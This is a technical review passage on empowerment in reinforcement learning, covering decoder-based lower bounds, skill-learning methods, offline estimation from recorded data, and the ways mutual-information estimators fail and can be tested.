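Empowerment depends on what the agent senses, as the pushable box showed. Karl and colleagues found another example when they placed four balls in one box. Each ball sensed its own position and velocity, along with 40 distance readings from a laser scanner. The balls avoided the walls, as a single ball had done, but they also moved closer to one another. This came from the choice of sensor, though an observer might have taken it for sociability. Near another ball, a small movement changes the laser readings a great deal, so the ball has more influence over what it senses. The balls still avoided collisions, which would have reduced their control.

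Learning from raw sensor data does not remove the choice. Latent-GCE and the latent model of Karl and colleagues both learn partly by reconstructing their observations, so they have to encode a screen of static along with the agent's body. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies a method that can leave the static out and uses no forward model. The agent learns skills, and a decoder uses the starting state and a later state to guess which skill the agent was using. The representation consists of whatever the decoder needs from each state.

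Their analysis divides the state into three parts. For a cleaning robot, the first could be its own position, which it controls. The second could be a conveyor belt that switches on by itself and carries the robot along, and the third a television that affects nothing. They prove that at least one way of maximising empowerment uses only skills that ignore the television. The television adds nothing to empowerment by itself, and reacting to it cannot widen the range of places the robot can reach. Other solutions that react to the television may be equally good, so their analysis also assumes that the policies and representations keep no more information than they need.

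In practice, they found the effect without enforcing that assumption. They added irrelevant noise to a maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen seen through images. The representation varied at least about a thousand times more with the relevant features than with the noise. Agents that later learned tasks from this representation did substantially better than those that learned from the noisy state. A competing method that relies on a latent forward predictor was sensitive to noise correlated over time.

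The starting state and the later state need separate representations. Two places may offer the same future options even though the agent reaches them in different ways, and the decoder can use that difference to identify the skill. In a small example, forcing the decoder to treat two such places alike reduced empowerment from one bit to zero. The method also has no general guarantee of keeping everything relevant. The proof that it does so requires the relevant part of the world to be deterministic and well connected, and the whole analysis assumes that the agent observes the full state.

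After discarding irrelevant features, an agent must still choose how finely to describe the relevant ones. Merging two outcomes can never raise empowerment, so the measure gives the agent no reason to simplify its description. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is Worth Representing?* with a simulated alchemy task. The learner changes the temperature, colour or weight of flasks and tries to learn which properties affect which. It can observe the results at a coarse, medium or fine setting. Finer settings distinguish more values but add more noise. Agents that chose the setting by ordinary empowerment preferred the fine one even when the medium one was more reliable. Dai and colleagues attribute this preference to a score that grows with the number of values. But channel capacity should also fall with noise, so the finding may depend partly on how they computed empowerment.

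Their alternative, representational empowerment, defines the channel within the agent. The inputs are edits to the agent's model, such as adding or removing a concept, and the outputs are the models it could end up with. To measure it, they count two models as different only if the agent can achieve different goals with them, so a distinction that never helps the agent reach a goal adds no empowerment.

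In the simulations, agents that chose the observation setting by representational empowerment and the experiments by ordinary empowerment scored 0.70 on recovering the causal structure of new tasks, where 1 is perfect. Agents that used ordinary empowerment for both scored 0.12, and agents that chose at random scored 0.37. Representational empowerment did not always lead agents to the best setting. When the coarse setting was the most reliable, agents with 1,000 experiments, enough to average out the noise, still chose the fine setting 91% of the time. Agents with only 20 experiments chose the coarse setting 59% of the time.

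Dai and colleagues also gave the task to 70 people, who chose the medium setting most often, on 43% of decisions. Representational empowerment was the best predictor of which setting they chose, while ordinary empowerment was the best predictor of which property they changed. In a last experiment, a language model proposed new concepts for two kinds of grid world. When the agent kept only the concepts that made more goals achievable, its success rates on unseen levels were 47% and 48%, compared with 3% and 6% when it kept every reliable proposal. Dai and colleagues treat this experiment as preliminary. It used a simplified score, had only three runs per condition, and failed on goals about relations between objects, which the language model had never proposed during training. Ji and colleagues, who work with learned skills at a larger scale, also consider how representation and empowerment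 interact to be an open question.

### Models of cause and effect

A forward model trained on a few records can learn accidental correlations, like the one between the buttons and the light. One response is to learn which variables influence which and let the model use only those connections. Once the agent has established that no button affects the light, it leaves the light out of the calculation.

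In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), the agent first learns a model by causal discovery, then improves it through exploration driven by empowerment, and finally learns a policy with the help of a curiosity reward. Seeking control can also help an agent learn causal structure, because it leads the agent to perform the kind of experiments that reveal causes. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that this may help explain how children and adults learn causal structure, and presents initial experiments on the idea.

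Causal models can also handle actions with delayed effects. Suppose a button opens a door after a delay that is equally likely to be one, two, three or four steps. One step after the agent presses the button, the door has opened in a quarter of cases, and the button gives the agent 0.14 bits of control over it. After four steps, the door has always opened, and the button gives the agent one full bit of control.

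*DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the causal structure and a distribution of delays for each effect, and computes empowerment from both. The agent begins with its basic actions, learns what they influence, trains a policy for each new effect it can produce, and uses these policies to discover further links. The paper reports that this method clearly outperformed others in two grid worlds with random delays, including a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. These worlds describe the state through named facts, such as whether the agent has wood, and the method assumes that the agent can observe every relevant cause. An agent that starts from camera images would first have to find such variables itself.

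## Estimating empowerment with decoders and learned skills

A forward model predicts the next state from an action. An agent can also learn a decoder, which guesses the action from the states before and after it. A decoder can guess well only if different actions have distinguishable results, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the agent's empowerment. Karl and colleagues trained their decoder on the predictions of a forward model, but a decoder can also learn directly from the agent's records.

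### The Barber–Agakov bound

Mutual information is symmetric, so there is a second way of splitting it into two terms:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result. The agent can compute it, because it knows its own source distribution. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the result is in. It depends on the posterior p(a | s′, s), the probability that the action was a, given that s turned into s′:

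H(A | S′, s) = −E[log2 p(a | s′, s)]

Here E[ ] stands for an average over actions drawn from the source distribution and the results that follow them. (E(s) is still the empowerment of a state.)

The agent doesn't know the true posterior, since working it out by Bayes' rule takes the transition probabilities of every action. But it can train a decoder q to approximate it. For any q,

log2 p(a | s′, s) = log2 q(a | s′, s) + log2 [ p(a | s′, s) / q(a | s′, s) ]

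Putting this into the two formulas above gives

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) + E[log2 q(a | s′, s)] + E[log2 ( p(a | s′, s) / q(a | s′, s) )]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true posterior and the decoder, averaged over results. KL divergence measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Dropping it leaves a lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003:

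I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log2 q(a | s′, s)]

The control that swaps left and right 10% of the time shows the size of the gap. Its true empowerment is 0.53 bits. After seeing the agent move left, a perfect decoder gives "left" a probability of 0.9, and the bound is exactly 0.53. A decoder that says 0.99 is overconfident, and the bound drops to 0.32 bits. The missing 0.21 bits are the KL divergence. A decoder that always says 0.5 gives a bound of zero, and one that says 0.9999 gives −0.33 bits, because its rare mistakes cost so much. None of these decoders can push the bound above the truth, as long as the averages are exact. (With a limited sample they are not.)

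The bound is much easier to estimate in practice than the forward split of the mutual information. The forward split needs p(s′ | a, s) and p(s′ | s) for every result, and the second is a sum over all actions. In the bound, as Mohamed and Rezende point out, the transition probabilities only determine how often each result appears in the average, so the agent never has to evaluate them. It acts, records what happens and averages log2 q over the records.

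Guessing actions also tends to be easier to learn than predicting states. Belikov gives the example of an agent in the central cell of a small grid. The agent could move to any of four cells, but once it has moved, only one action explains the move. The difference is much greater with camera images, because a forward model has to spread probability over possible pictures while the decoder chooses among a handful of actions.

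However, the decoder depends on the source distribution, so it needs refitting whenever that distribution changes. For example, if an agent starts pressing one button more often, the probability that this button caused a given result changes.

### Reading empowerment off the normaliser

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over source distributions, so estimating it means improving both the decoder and the source. A better decoder raises the lower bound toward the current source's mutual information, and a better source raises that mutual information toward its maximum. Mohamed and Rezende alternate between the two updates.

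The decoder is a network trained on records of a starting state, a sequence of actions and a final state. It takes the two states as input and predicts the first action, then the second action given the first, and so on. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the actions the agent took as the correct answers.

To update the source, they hold the decoder fixed and score each action sequence by how well the decoder recovers it on average:

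u(a) = average over s′ of log2 q(a | s′, s)

The best source for this decoder is then

new p(a) = 2^u(a) / Z(s)

The normaliser Z(s) is the sum of 2^u(a) over all sequences, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this source into the bound cancels everything except log2 Z(s), which is the estimate of empowerment.

With exact tables, the decoder method is the same algorithm as Blahut–Arimoto, as the example of the agent whose move north works half the time shows. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose staying or moving. If it ends up in the northern cell, an exact decoder gives moving a probability of 1. If it is still in its old cell, the decoder gives staying a probability of 2/3 and moving 1/3. The scores are −0.585 for staying and −0.792 for moving, so Z is 0.667 + 0.577 = 1.244. The new probability of moving is 0.464, the same as after one round of Blahut–Arimoto,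 and the estimate is log2 1.244 = 0.315 bits. Refitting the decoder to the new source raises the estimate to 0.317 bits. The advantage of the decoder version is that networks can replace the tables.

Summing over millions of sequences to find Z is infeasible. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a network h(a | s), which gives probabilities for sequences, and a number ψ(s) for each state, so that log2 h(a | s) + ψ(s) matches the decoder's log-probabilities. Since h sums to one, ψ has to account for log2 Z. After training, estimating the empowerment of a new state takes one pass through a network, and computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

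They also cap the entropy of the source, which could otherwise grow without limit when actions are continuous. The cap introduces a weight β that multiplies the scores, and the estimate becomes ψ(s)/β. Unless β is 1, the entropy term has a different weight than in the mutual information, so the estimate is no longer strictly the bound.

To check the method, Mohamed and Rezende used rooms and mazes small enough for the exact calculation, with at most 400 states and a horizon of five steps. Their networks saw only 20-by-20-pixel images. The exact and estimated maps both peaked in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the true values and an R² of 0.90. If R² were the square of the correlation, it would also be 1.00, so the lower figure presumably means that the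 estimates lay on a straight line but were somewhat off in scale or level. Such an error would not affect the choices of an agent that only compares neighbouring states. The check covered only small worlds in which nothing moved except the agent.

Worlds with movable objects have too many states to compare the estimates with exact values, so the evidence is whether the maps and behaviour make sense. In two rooms joined by a locked door, estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a maze filling with lava, an agent that always chose the action with the highest expected empowerment built a wall across a corridor and survived behind it.

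In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende also tried model-based versions, including one that ran sampled action sequences through a model of the environment. They found these versions less efficient and found accurate models hard to learn, though they were judging the models of the time.

### Why fixed plans understate control

Mohamed and Rezende kept the open-loop definition, in which the agent commits to the whole sequence in advance. This can fail badly in a noisy world. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) illustrates the problem with a "dangerous" grid world, where a narrow corridor leads to an open square with a chessboard floor. Only left and right are safe on cells of one colour, and only up and down are safe on cells of the other. Any other action drops the agent into a trap, where it stays for a long time. A safe move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where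 it was.

An agent that looks at the floor before each step never falls into the trap. An agent with a fixed plan has to alternate between the two kinds of move, so if one move fails, the next is the wrong kind for the cell. If moves fail 10% of the time, a six-step plan avoids the trap 59% of the time and a twenty-step plan 14%.

Gregor and his co-authors computed exact open-loop empowerment for this world with horizons of one to six steps. It was low in the square, fell as the horizon grew, and was highest in the corridor. An agent that maximised it would therefore stay in the corridor, although with closed-loop control the number of cells it can reach from the middle of the square grows quadratically with the number of steps. They compare this to crossing a city on foot, which is quite safe unless you decide every step before leaving home. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use open-loop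 plans even to measure empowerment.

### Variational Intrinsic Control

Their alternative makes the input to the channel a skill (an "option" in the paper). A skill is a policy that reads the current state before every action and can decide when to stop. The agent draws a skill z from a source distribution p(z | s₀) and follows it to a final state s_f. A decoder then tries to name the skill from the starting and final states. The reward for the whole episode is

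r = log2 q(z | s₀, s_f) − log2 p(z | s₀)

The skill's policy learns from this reward, the decoder learns from the skill that was actually used, and the source makes skills with high rewards more likely. As with single actions, equal probabilities would understate the agent's control if several skills had the same outcome. The average of r is the Barber–Agakov bound with skills in place of action sequences. The algorithm also tracks the average reward from each state to stabilize training, and this average is also an estimate of empowerment.

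In a small grid where the agent was pushed in a random direction after a fifth of its steps, it learned 30 skills, each heading for a different area. With neural networks instead of linear functions, the method failed until the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of skills, only some runs succeeded.

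A more basic problem is that the reward can also discourage exploration. When a skill reaches a state the agent has never seen, the decoder can't infer which skill led there, so the reward is low and the agent learns to avoid that state. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes this as a penalty on unseen states. An agent seeking control should seek out these states, since they may offer options it doesn't yet have.

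A second algorithm in the paper drops the separate skill codes. One network chooses the actions, and another predicts each of those actions using the same information plus the final observation. The second network can be trained on any experience, including random movement, which makes training easier. In a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks to push around, the estimate reached 10.2 bits, or about 1,200 distinguishable outcomes. In another test, the agent observed pictures of two handwritten digits. Its actions could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting was selected at random from 60,000 samples. The estimate reached 6.6 bits, which corresponds to 99.5 outcomes where 100 were controllable, so the random handwriting added nothing to it.

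Gregor and colleagues also used this algorithm to compare reacting agents with agents that knew only where they had started. A random push followed every step. They report the results as numbers of reachable states, converted to bits here:

| World | Steps | Fixed plan (bits) | Reacting (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 by 6 | 6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
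| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

In the largest world, that is about 46 reachable states compared with fewer than five. These estimates come from trained networks, so some of the difference could be due to one network training better than the other. But the theory predicts a difference in this direction, and the gap widens in larger worlds with more steps, as it should if errors accumulate along a fixed plan.

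### What skill-learning methods measure

Later methods mostly gave up learning the source distribution. They draw skills from a fixed one, usually uniform, which *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) credits with making training stable enough for continuous control. With a fixed source, H(Z) is a constant, and the bound becomes

I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + E[log2 q(z | s)]

The only thing left for the policy to improve is how easily the decoder recognises each skill. If every episode begins in the state s₀, the quantities line up in a fixed order:

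decoder's score ≤ effective empowerment of these skills ≤ potential empowerment of s₀

If episodes begin in different places, the same holds for the averages over them. The potential empowerment must refer to the same kind of outcome, which differs between methods.

The number of skills also limits the estimate. An agent with eight skills can measure at most three bits of empowerment, even in the locked room with the key, where the sixteen places within reach amount to four bits.

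DIAYN, short for *Diversity Is All You Need*, draws the outcome from anywhere along the skill's path. Its reward at every step is log q(z | s) − log p(z), plus a bonus for more random actions within each skill. That bonus isn't part of the mutual information, so the total that DIAYN maximises is not a bound on empowerment. Because the reward applies to every state along the path, DIAYN also discourages two skills from passing through the same state. Belikov gives the example of a robot that could put a spoon in a mug either by placing it there or by scooping it up with the mug. DIAYN would discourage the robot from learning both skills because they end in the same state.

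DADS (*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*) learns skills with predictable transitions and a model of the dynamics, which it can later use to plan a sequence of skills for a task. It is the closest of these methods to the forward models of the previous section, but its model works with whole skills instead of single actions.

The third method has a more complicated relation to empowerment. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, introduce contrastive successor features. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) Each skill z is a direction, a vector of length one. A network φ turns states into vectors, and a transition from s to s′ scores

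f(s, s′, z) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The score is high when the transition moves the representation in the skill's direction. In this method the channel's output is the pair of consecutive states, and the bound, in natural logarithms, is

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[f(s, s′, z)] − E[log (average over z′ of e^f(s, s′, z′))]

The first term is the score for the transition under the skill the agent used. The second compares it with the scores for the same transition under other skills, which is why the method is called contrastive. This is still the Barber–Agakov bound, with a decoder built from f.

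The network φ learns from both terms, but the policy's reward is the first term alone. With two skills, coded +1 and −1, a skill that moves the representation by 1 in its own direction gives a full bound of 0.82 bits and a first term of 1. If the skill moves it by 3, the full bound rises only to almost 1 bit, the maximum for two skills, while the first term rises to 3 and keeps growing with distance. An agent trained on the full bound can therefore stop once its skills are recognisable, while one trained on the first term still gains by going further.

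On a simulated four-legged robot, the method failed to discover skills when the policy's reward included both terms. Across six robot tasks, the version with the shortened reward roughly matched METRA, the strongest earlier method, and beat DIAYN and DADS in most settings. METRA's inventors had argued for replacing mutual information with a different measure of dependence, but Zheng and colleagues respond that METRA can be explained in terms of mutual information. By their account, however, the policy maximises a lower bound on the mutual information minus a second information term, so the best-performing version doesn't simply maximise effective empowerment. The choice of f also matters, since the other forms they tried performed very badly.

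Belikov illustrates the underlying weakness with an agent at the centre of a disc. The agent could assign each skill a slice of the disc and move a tiny distance into the right slice. A decoder with precise enough sensors would identify every skill correctly, even though the agent had barely moved.

### Learning skills is not yet seeking empowered states

All of these methods increase what the agent can do from its starting state, but none rewards it for moving to a state where it could do more. Suppose an agent in the locked room learns sixteen skills, and in eight of them it fetches the key and goes out to a different place in the corridor. It then has four bits of effective empowerment from its starting state. In each episode it follows one skill, ends up in the corresponding place and begins again. An agent that sought empowered states would instead pick up the key and stay close to the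 door, whichever skills it had practised.

To seek empowerment, an agent also needs an empowerment estimate for each state it might occupy and a policy that receives this estimate as its reward. DIAYN provides neither, and Belikov notes that its objective also doesn't specify how the agent should combine its skills. Variational Intrinsic Control does estimate empowerment for each starting state, and Gregor and his co-authors suggest that an empowerment-maximising agent could use this estimate.

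They add that such an agent should seek the control it expects to have once it has learned, rather than simply go where its current estimate is highest. Something the agent can't learn to do is of no use to it, even if it is possible. An estimate based on present skills will tend to favor familiar places, but a place where the agent has learned nothing so far may offer a lot of control after practice.

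### Potential empowerment from a fixed dataset

The skill-learning methods also need the agent to try out its skills while it learns them. For a robot this can be slow or dangerous, and many recordings from other robots or human operators may already exist. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from such recordings alone. The robots and operators in them weren't following the agent's skills, so the recordings don't provide the correct skill labels needed to train a decoder.

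Their channel runs from one of 50 equally likely skills to a future state s⁺ at a random later time. The time is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is 0.99. Write p_z(s⁺ | s) for the distribution of future states under skill z. Effective empowerment depends on the skills only through these distributions:

effective empowerment = average over z and s⁺ of log2 [ p_z(s⁺ | s) / average over z′ of p_z′(s⁺ | s) ]

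If the method can learn how each skill's future states are distributed, it needs no decoder and no trial runs. It learns them by temporal differences, which means correcting the prediction at one state with the prediction at the next:

p_z(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [s⁺ = s] + γ · average over s′ of p_z(s⁺ | s′)

The square bracket is 1 if the future state is the current state and 0 otherwise. An update needs only one recorded transition, which supplies the next state. The skill's own policy supplies the action taken there.

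The method can therefore evaluate behaviour that nobody recorded. Suppose one recording shows a robot going from A to B, and another shows it going from B to C. A skill that goes from A through B to C and stays there appears in neither recording. With γ at 0.9 to keep the numbers simple, the rule gives C a probability of 1 from C, then 0.9 from B, then 0.81 from A. The remaining 0.19 from A is split between A (0.10) and B (0.09).

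While it learns these distributions, the method also changes the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart. Searching for the maximum in this way turns effective empowerment into potential empowerment. A penalty keeps the skills' actions close to those in the data, because the learned distributions are unreliable for actions missing from the data. After a million training steps, the method freezes the networks and estimates empowerment at any state from samples.

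To make sampling easy, it represents the future states of each skill as a round Gaussian in a learned space, with the same width for all skills. It also adds a little noise to the actions. Like the noise in the Gaussian-process method, this keeps nearly every state from scoring the maximum. Yet on one maze the estimate hardly changed when the noise varied a thousandfold. This suggests that something else, perhaps the fixed width of the Gaussians, determines how far apart two futures must be to count as different. If so, the number of bits depends partly on the width chosen.

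Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated robots. In a maze, the estimate for a four-legged robot peaked at corridor junctions and fell in dead ends. In an arena with a ball, it was highest beside the ball, dropped as soon as the robot kicked the ball away, and rose again as the robot walked after it. The estimate collapsed at the entrances of teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit, as it should, because the agent could not influence where it would come out. A robot arm's empowerment rose as it grasped a block and fell while it carried the block through the air, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold the block.

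There were no existing methods for this setting, so they adapted four that normally learn from live experience:

| Adapted method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive features | Recorded action to future state | Reasonable but noisy, coarse trends only |
| Contrastive, with a learned imitation of the recorded behaviour | Recorded action to future state | Failed |
| Donsker–Varadhan bound | Recorded action to future state | Virtually unbounded values |
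| Offline version of DADS | Skill to future state | At its ceiling almost everywhere |

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four estimates measure how much the recorded actions mattered rather than empowerment, and they could be small in a state with plenty of unused options. The fourth shares little with DADS beyond the idea of skills. It has no policy, and it assigns a skill to each recording based on where the recording ended. The skill label therefore carries information about the outcome even if the agent could not have caused it, so the estimate unsurprisingly reaches its maximum of log2 15 = 3.9 bits.

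The larger limitation is that Garg and colleagues judged all the maps by eye. The maps are plausible, but nobody can compute the true values in these environments, so the study has no check against exact values like Mohamed and Rezende's. The method also learns the future-state distributions instead of observing them, so its estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The estimate also depends on what the recordings contain. One dataset consisted of short fragments in which a robot near the ball was nearly always dribbling it. When the penalty for departing from the data was ten times stronger than usual, every learned skill was a form of dribbling, and the map showed a drop in empowerment at the ball's location because the estimator missed the robot's option of walking away. In general, the penalty had to stay within about a factor of ten to give good estimates.

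Finally, they used the frozen estimate to help agents explore in tasks that reward only reaching a goal. Adding it as a reward at every step could keep an agent from ever leaving a junction, so they instead trained a network to predict the highest empowerment along a path, and gave the agent a bonus for actions on paths with a high peak. The bonus shrank to zero halfway through training. Across nine combinations of task and dataset, with five runs each, the bonus improved the agent's performance in five and made little difference in the other four. It also helped on several tasks when they combined it with a standard novelty reward. They tried three bonus sizes for each combination and reported the best, so some of the advantage may come from that selection. In the maze where they show results for all three sizes, though, each one beat the agent without a bonus.

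## How the estimates fail and how to test them

An agent rewarded for estimated empowerment goes wherever the estimate is high, so the most damaging errors are those that change how states rank by empowerment.

### States the decoder knows well

Suppose two rooms each offer four actions with four distinguishable results, so both have an empowerment of 2 bits. The agent has spent most of its time in the first room, where the decoder gives the true action a probability of 1. In the second room, the decoder gives it only 0.7. If the agent chooses all four actions equally often, the estimate is 2 + log2 q bits, where q is the probability the decoder gives the true action. This is 2.00 bits in the first room and 1.49 in the second. The 0.51-bit shortfall is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the decoder. The second room's estimate is even lower than that of a room with three distinguishable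 results, which is 1.58 bits if the decoder always gives the true action a probability of 1.

The agent then stays in the first room, and the decoder gets no new records from the second. One sign of this is a score that rises with the number of visits although the agent's behaviour there hasn't changed. To test for it, a researcher can freeze the policy, collect the same number of trials in every state and retrain the decoder on them. If the gap between two states' scores closes, it came from the decoder.

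*Intrinsically motivated option learning* notes that when the agent also learns its source distribution, the reward represents empowerment adequately only after both the source and the decoder have converged. Until then, the reward is noisy and makes training unstable.

More training does not always close the gap. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness in the environment biases the reward in the algorithm by Gregor and colleagues that uses no skill codes, so the agent settles on a worse policy than it could have found. Adding a model of the dynamics reduced the bias. The earlier comparison of fixed plans with reacting agents used this algorithm in grids with random pushes, so the bias may have affected those figures.

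The records can also be unbalanced from the start. A robot arm that moves at random rarely touches the object in front of it, and without contact its actions don't affect the object. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* that nearly all the early records then come from states with zero empowerment, which makes it hard to train an accurate estimator. Their robot starts with a curiosity reward for changes in the object that its model fails to predict. Once the average prediction error passes a threshold, which they take to mean that the arm has begun to handle the object, they shift the weight from curiosity to empowerment.

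### Limits set by the number of samples

A contrastive estimator compares the action that led to an outcome with the other actions in the same batch, the set of records that the program processes together. With K records in a batch, the estimate is

average of log2 [ f(a, s′) / (mean of f over the K actions in the batch) ]

where the network f gives a positive score to each pairing of an action with an outcome. The mean includes the true action, so it is at least f(a, s′)/K, and the ratio can't exceed K. A batch of 256 therefore gives at most 8 bits.

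*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proved that this estimate is a lower bound, so on average it never exceeds the true value. But a state with 10 bits of empowerment and one with 12 can both score just under 8, and the agent then has no reason to prefer the better one. Raising the ceiling to 12 bits takes a batch of 4,096. Since the network scores every action against every outcome, the larger batch requires almost 17 million scores instead of about 65,000. A researcher can test whether the ceiling matters by doubling the batch size. If the estimate rises by nearly a whole bit, the batch size was limiting it.

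Other estimators have no built-in ceiling, but they can't offer strong guarantees either. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number that lies below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that for 50 samples or more, this number will be at most

2 log2 N + 7.2 bits

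with a probability of at least 96%. (They write it as 2 ln N + 5 in natural units.) The limit is 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 for a million.

The proof depends on how often outcomes repeat in a sample. If an agent draws 1,000 outcomes from a million equally likely ones, there is a 61% chance that no outcome appears twice. The sample then looks just like one drawn from a trillion outcomes, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution has to allow for the possibility that there are only a million.

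This limit hardly matters in a grid world, since 27 bits corresponds to more than a hundred million outcomes. It matters more for camera images, where the true information could be hundreds of bits. The theorem also assumes that the method uses no knowledge of the distribution, but an agent knows its own source distribution. Suppose the agent sets 40 switches at random, and a decoder reads all 40 settings correctly from the result in each of 1,000 new trials. With 99% confidence, the decoder's error rate is below 0.5%, which implies that the mutual information is above 39 bits. McAllester and Stratos say that bounds for specific distributions might not be subject to the limit.

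A further problem is variance. The Donsker–Varadhan estimator, whose neural-network version is MINE, also scores pairs with a network f:

average of f over real pairs − log2 (average of 2^f over shuffled pairs)

A shuffled pair combines one record's action with another record's outcome. The second average depends heavily on the few shuffled pairs that happen to look real. Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the variance of a close relative of this estimator is at least (2^I − 1)/n, even if the network has learned the ideal scores. Here I is the true information in bits, n is the number of shuffled pairs, and the variance is for an estimate in nats. The same lower bound applies to MINE in the limit of large n.

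With 256 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 0.5 bits when the true value is 5 bits, and at least 2.9 bits when it is 10. Keeping the error steady requires twice as many pairs for every extra bit. A sign of too few pairs is an estimate that varies widely from batch to batch. If it varies by more than the difference in empowerment between two states, the agent is choosing between them largely by chance.

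Song and Ermon also proposed three tests that don't require knowing the true value. The estimate should be zero for two independent variables. Processing the data should never increase it, and appending a processed copy of the data should leave it unchanged. It should double for two independent copies of the same problem. No estimator passed all three tests on pictures of digits and objects. When the information was high, estimates from methods that compare real pairs with shuffled ones failed to double, and in the worst cases the second copy added almost nothing. Estimates from a method that models the probabilities directly doubled almost perfectly, but they were not reliably zero for independent pictures.

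The doubling test also applies to empowerment. An agent that controls one position on each of two separate open grids has 7.40 bits of empowerment over two steps, twice the 3.70 bits for one grid. A contrastive estimator with a batch of 64 can estimate the single grid's empowerment correctly, but its estimate for the pair can't exceed 6 bits.

### Estimates that are not lower bounds

The Donsker–Varadhan formula never exceeds the true mutual information when its averages are exact, but Poole and colleagues show that it is neither a lower nor an upper bound when the averages are taken over a sample.

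Suppose a state offers 1,024 actions, each with its own outcome, so its empowerment is 10 bits. The network gives every matching pair a score of 20 and every other pair a score of 0. With exact averages, the formula gives just under 10 bits. But a sample of 256 shuffled pairs has a 78% chance of containing no matches, in which case the second term is zero and the estimate is 20 bits. Averaged over many batches, the estimate is about 17 bits. If the network raises the matching score to 40, the average rises to about 33 bits, so training to increase the estimate can push it up indefinitely. This may be why Garg and colleagues got virtually unbounded values from the same estimator.

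The error comes from the size of the sample, not from memorised records, so using more shuffled pairs will expose it but fresh data will not. The inflated estimate falls toward 10 bits as the shuffled sample grows, while a contrastive estimate at its ceiling rises with a larger batch.

The error doesn't always go in the same direction. In *DEMI*, Liao, Moyer and colleagues (2020) tested several estimators on Gaussian variables with known mutual information. MINE's estimates were too high with 20 dimensions and much too low with 50. An agent using MINE could therefore misjudge whether a state with many controllable variables has more empowerment than one with few.

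Another estimator trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, then averages the log-odds it assigns to the real pairs. If the classifier is perfect and there are equal numbers of both kinds, this average is the mutual information. For the control that swaps left and right 10% of the time, the correct value is 0.53 bits. A classifier that doubles every log-odds value gives 1.06 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two actions. Overconfidence can therefore raise this estimate, whereas in a decoder it lowers the bound.

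Dai, Xu and colleagues used the output of such a network as the reward on one of their two simulated robots. They had also tested their estimators on variables whose mutual information was known. In the hardest case, where the true average was 1.68 bits, the typical error with 60,000 samples was 0.23 bits for the decoder bound and 0.62 bits for the classifier-style estimate. Yet the classifier-style estimate worked better on the first robot, while the decoder bound worked better on the other. Liao and colleagues, who average a classifier's log-odds on held-out data, report that their method was the best or close to the best in all their tests.

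An estimate can therefore be accurate without being a lower bound, but then a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent has at least that much control. This matters because the agent seeks high scores.

### Outcomes that lie too close together

In a continuous world without noise, empowerment is usually infinite. For example, if an agent can stop anywhere along a 70-centimetre track, it can reach infinitely many positions, and a perfect sensor can distinguish all of them.

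Methods with K skills cannot score above log2 K bits, which hides this infinity. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) shows that the entropy term reaches this limit when the agent chooses the skills equally often. Gregor and colleagues trained 30 skills, so their estimate could never exceed 4.91 bits. Eight skills score 3 bits whether they stop a metre apart or a thousandth of a millimetre apart, as long as the decoder can identify them. This is still a problem, since *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes mutual information with a learned decoder as a common objective.

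Adding noise to the outcome restores a sense of distance. Suppose the agent can stop anywhere within a stretch of length R, and noise then moves the result by up to w/2 in either direction, with every shift equally likely. The results can spread over a length of at most R + w, while the noise alone covers w. When R is a whole multiple of w, the capacity is

log2((R + w)/w) = log2(1 + R/w)

and the best source distribution uses stopping points exactly w apart.

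| Length within reach | Eight skills, no noise | Capacity, noise 10 cm wide | Capacity, noise 1 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 70 cm | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 6.15 bits |
| 150 cm | 3.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 7.24 bits |

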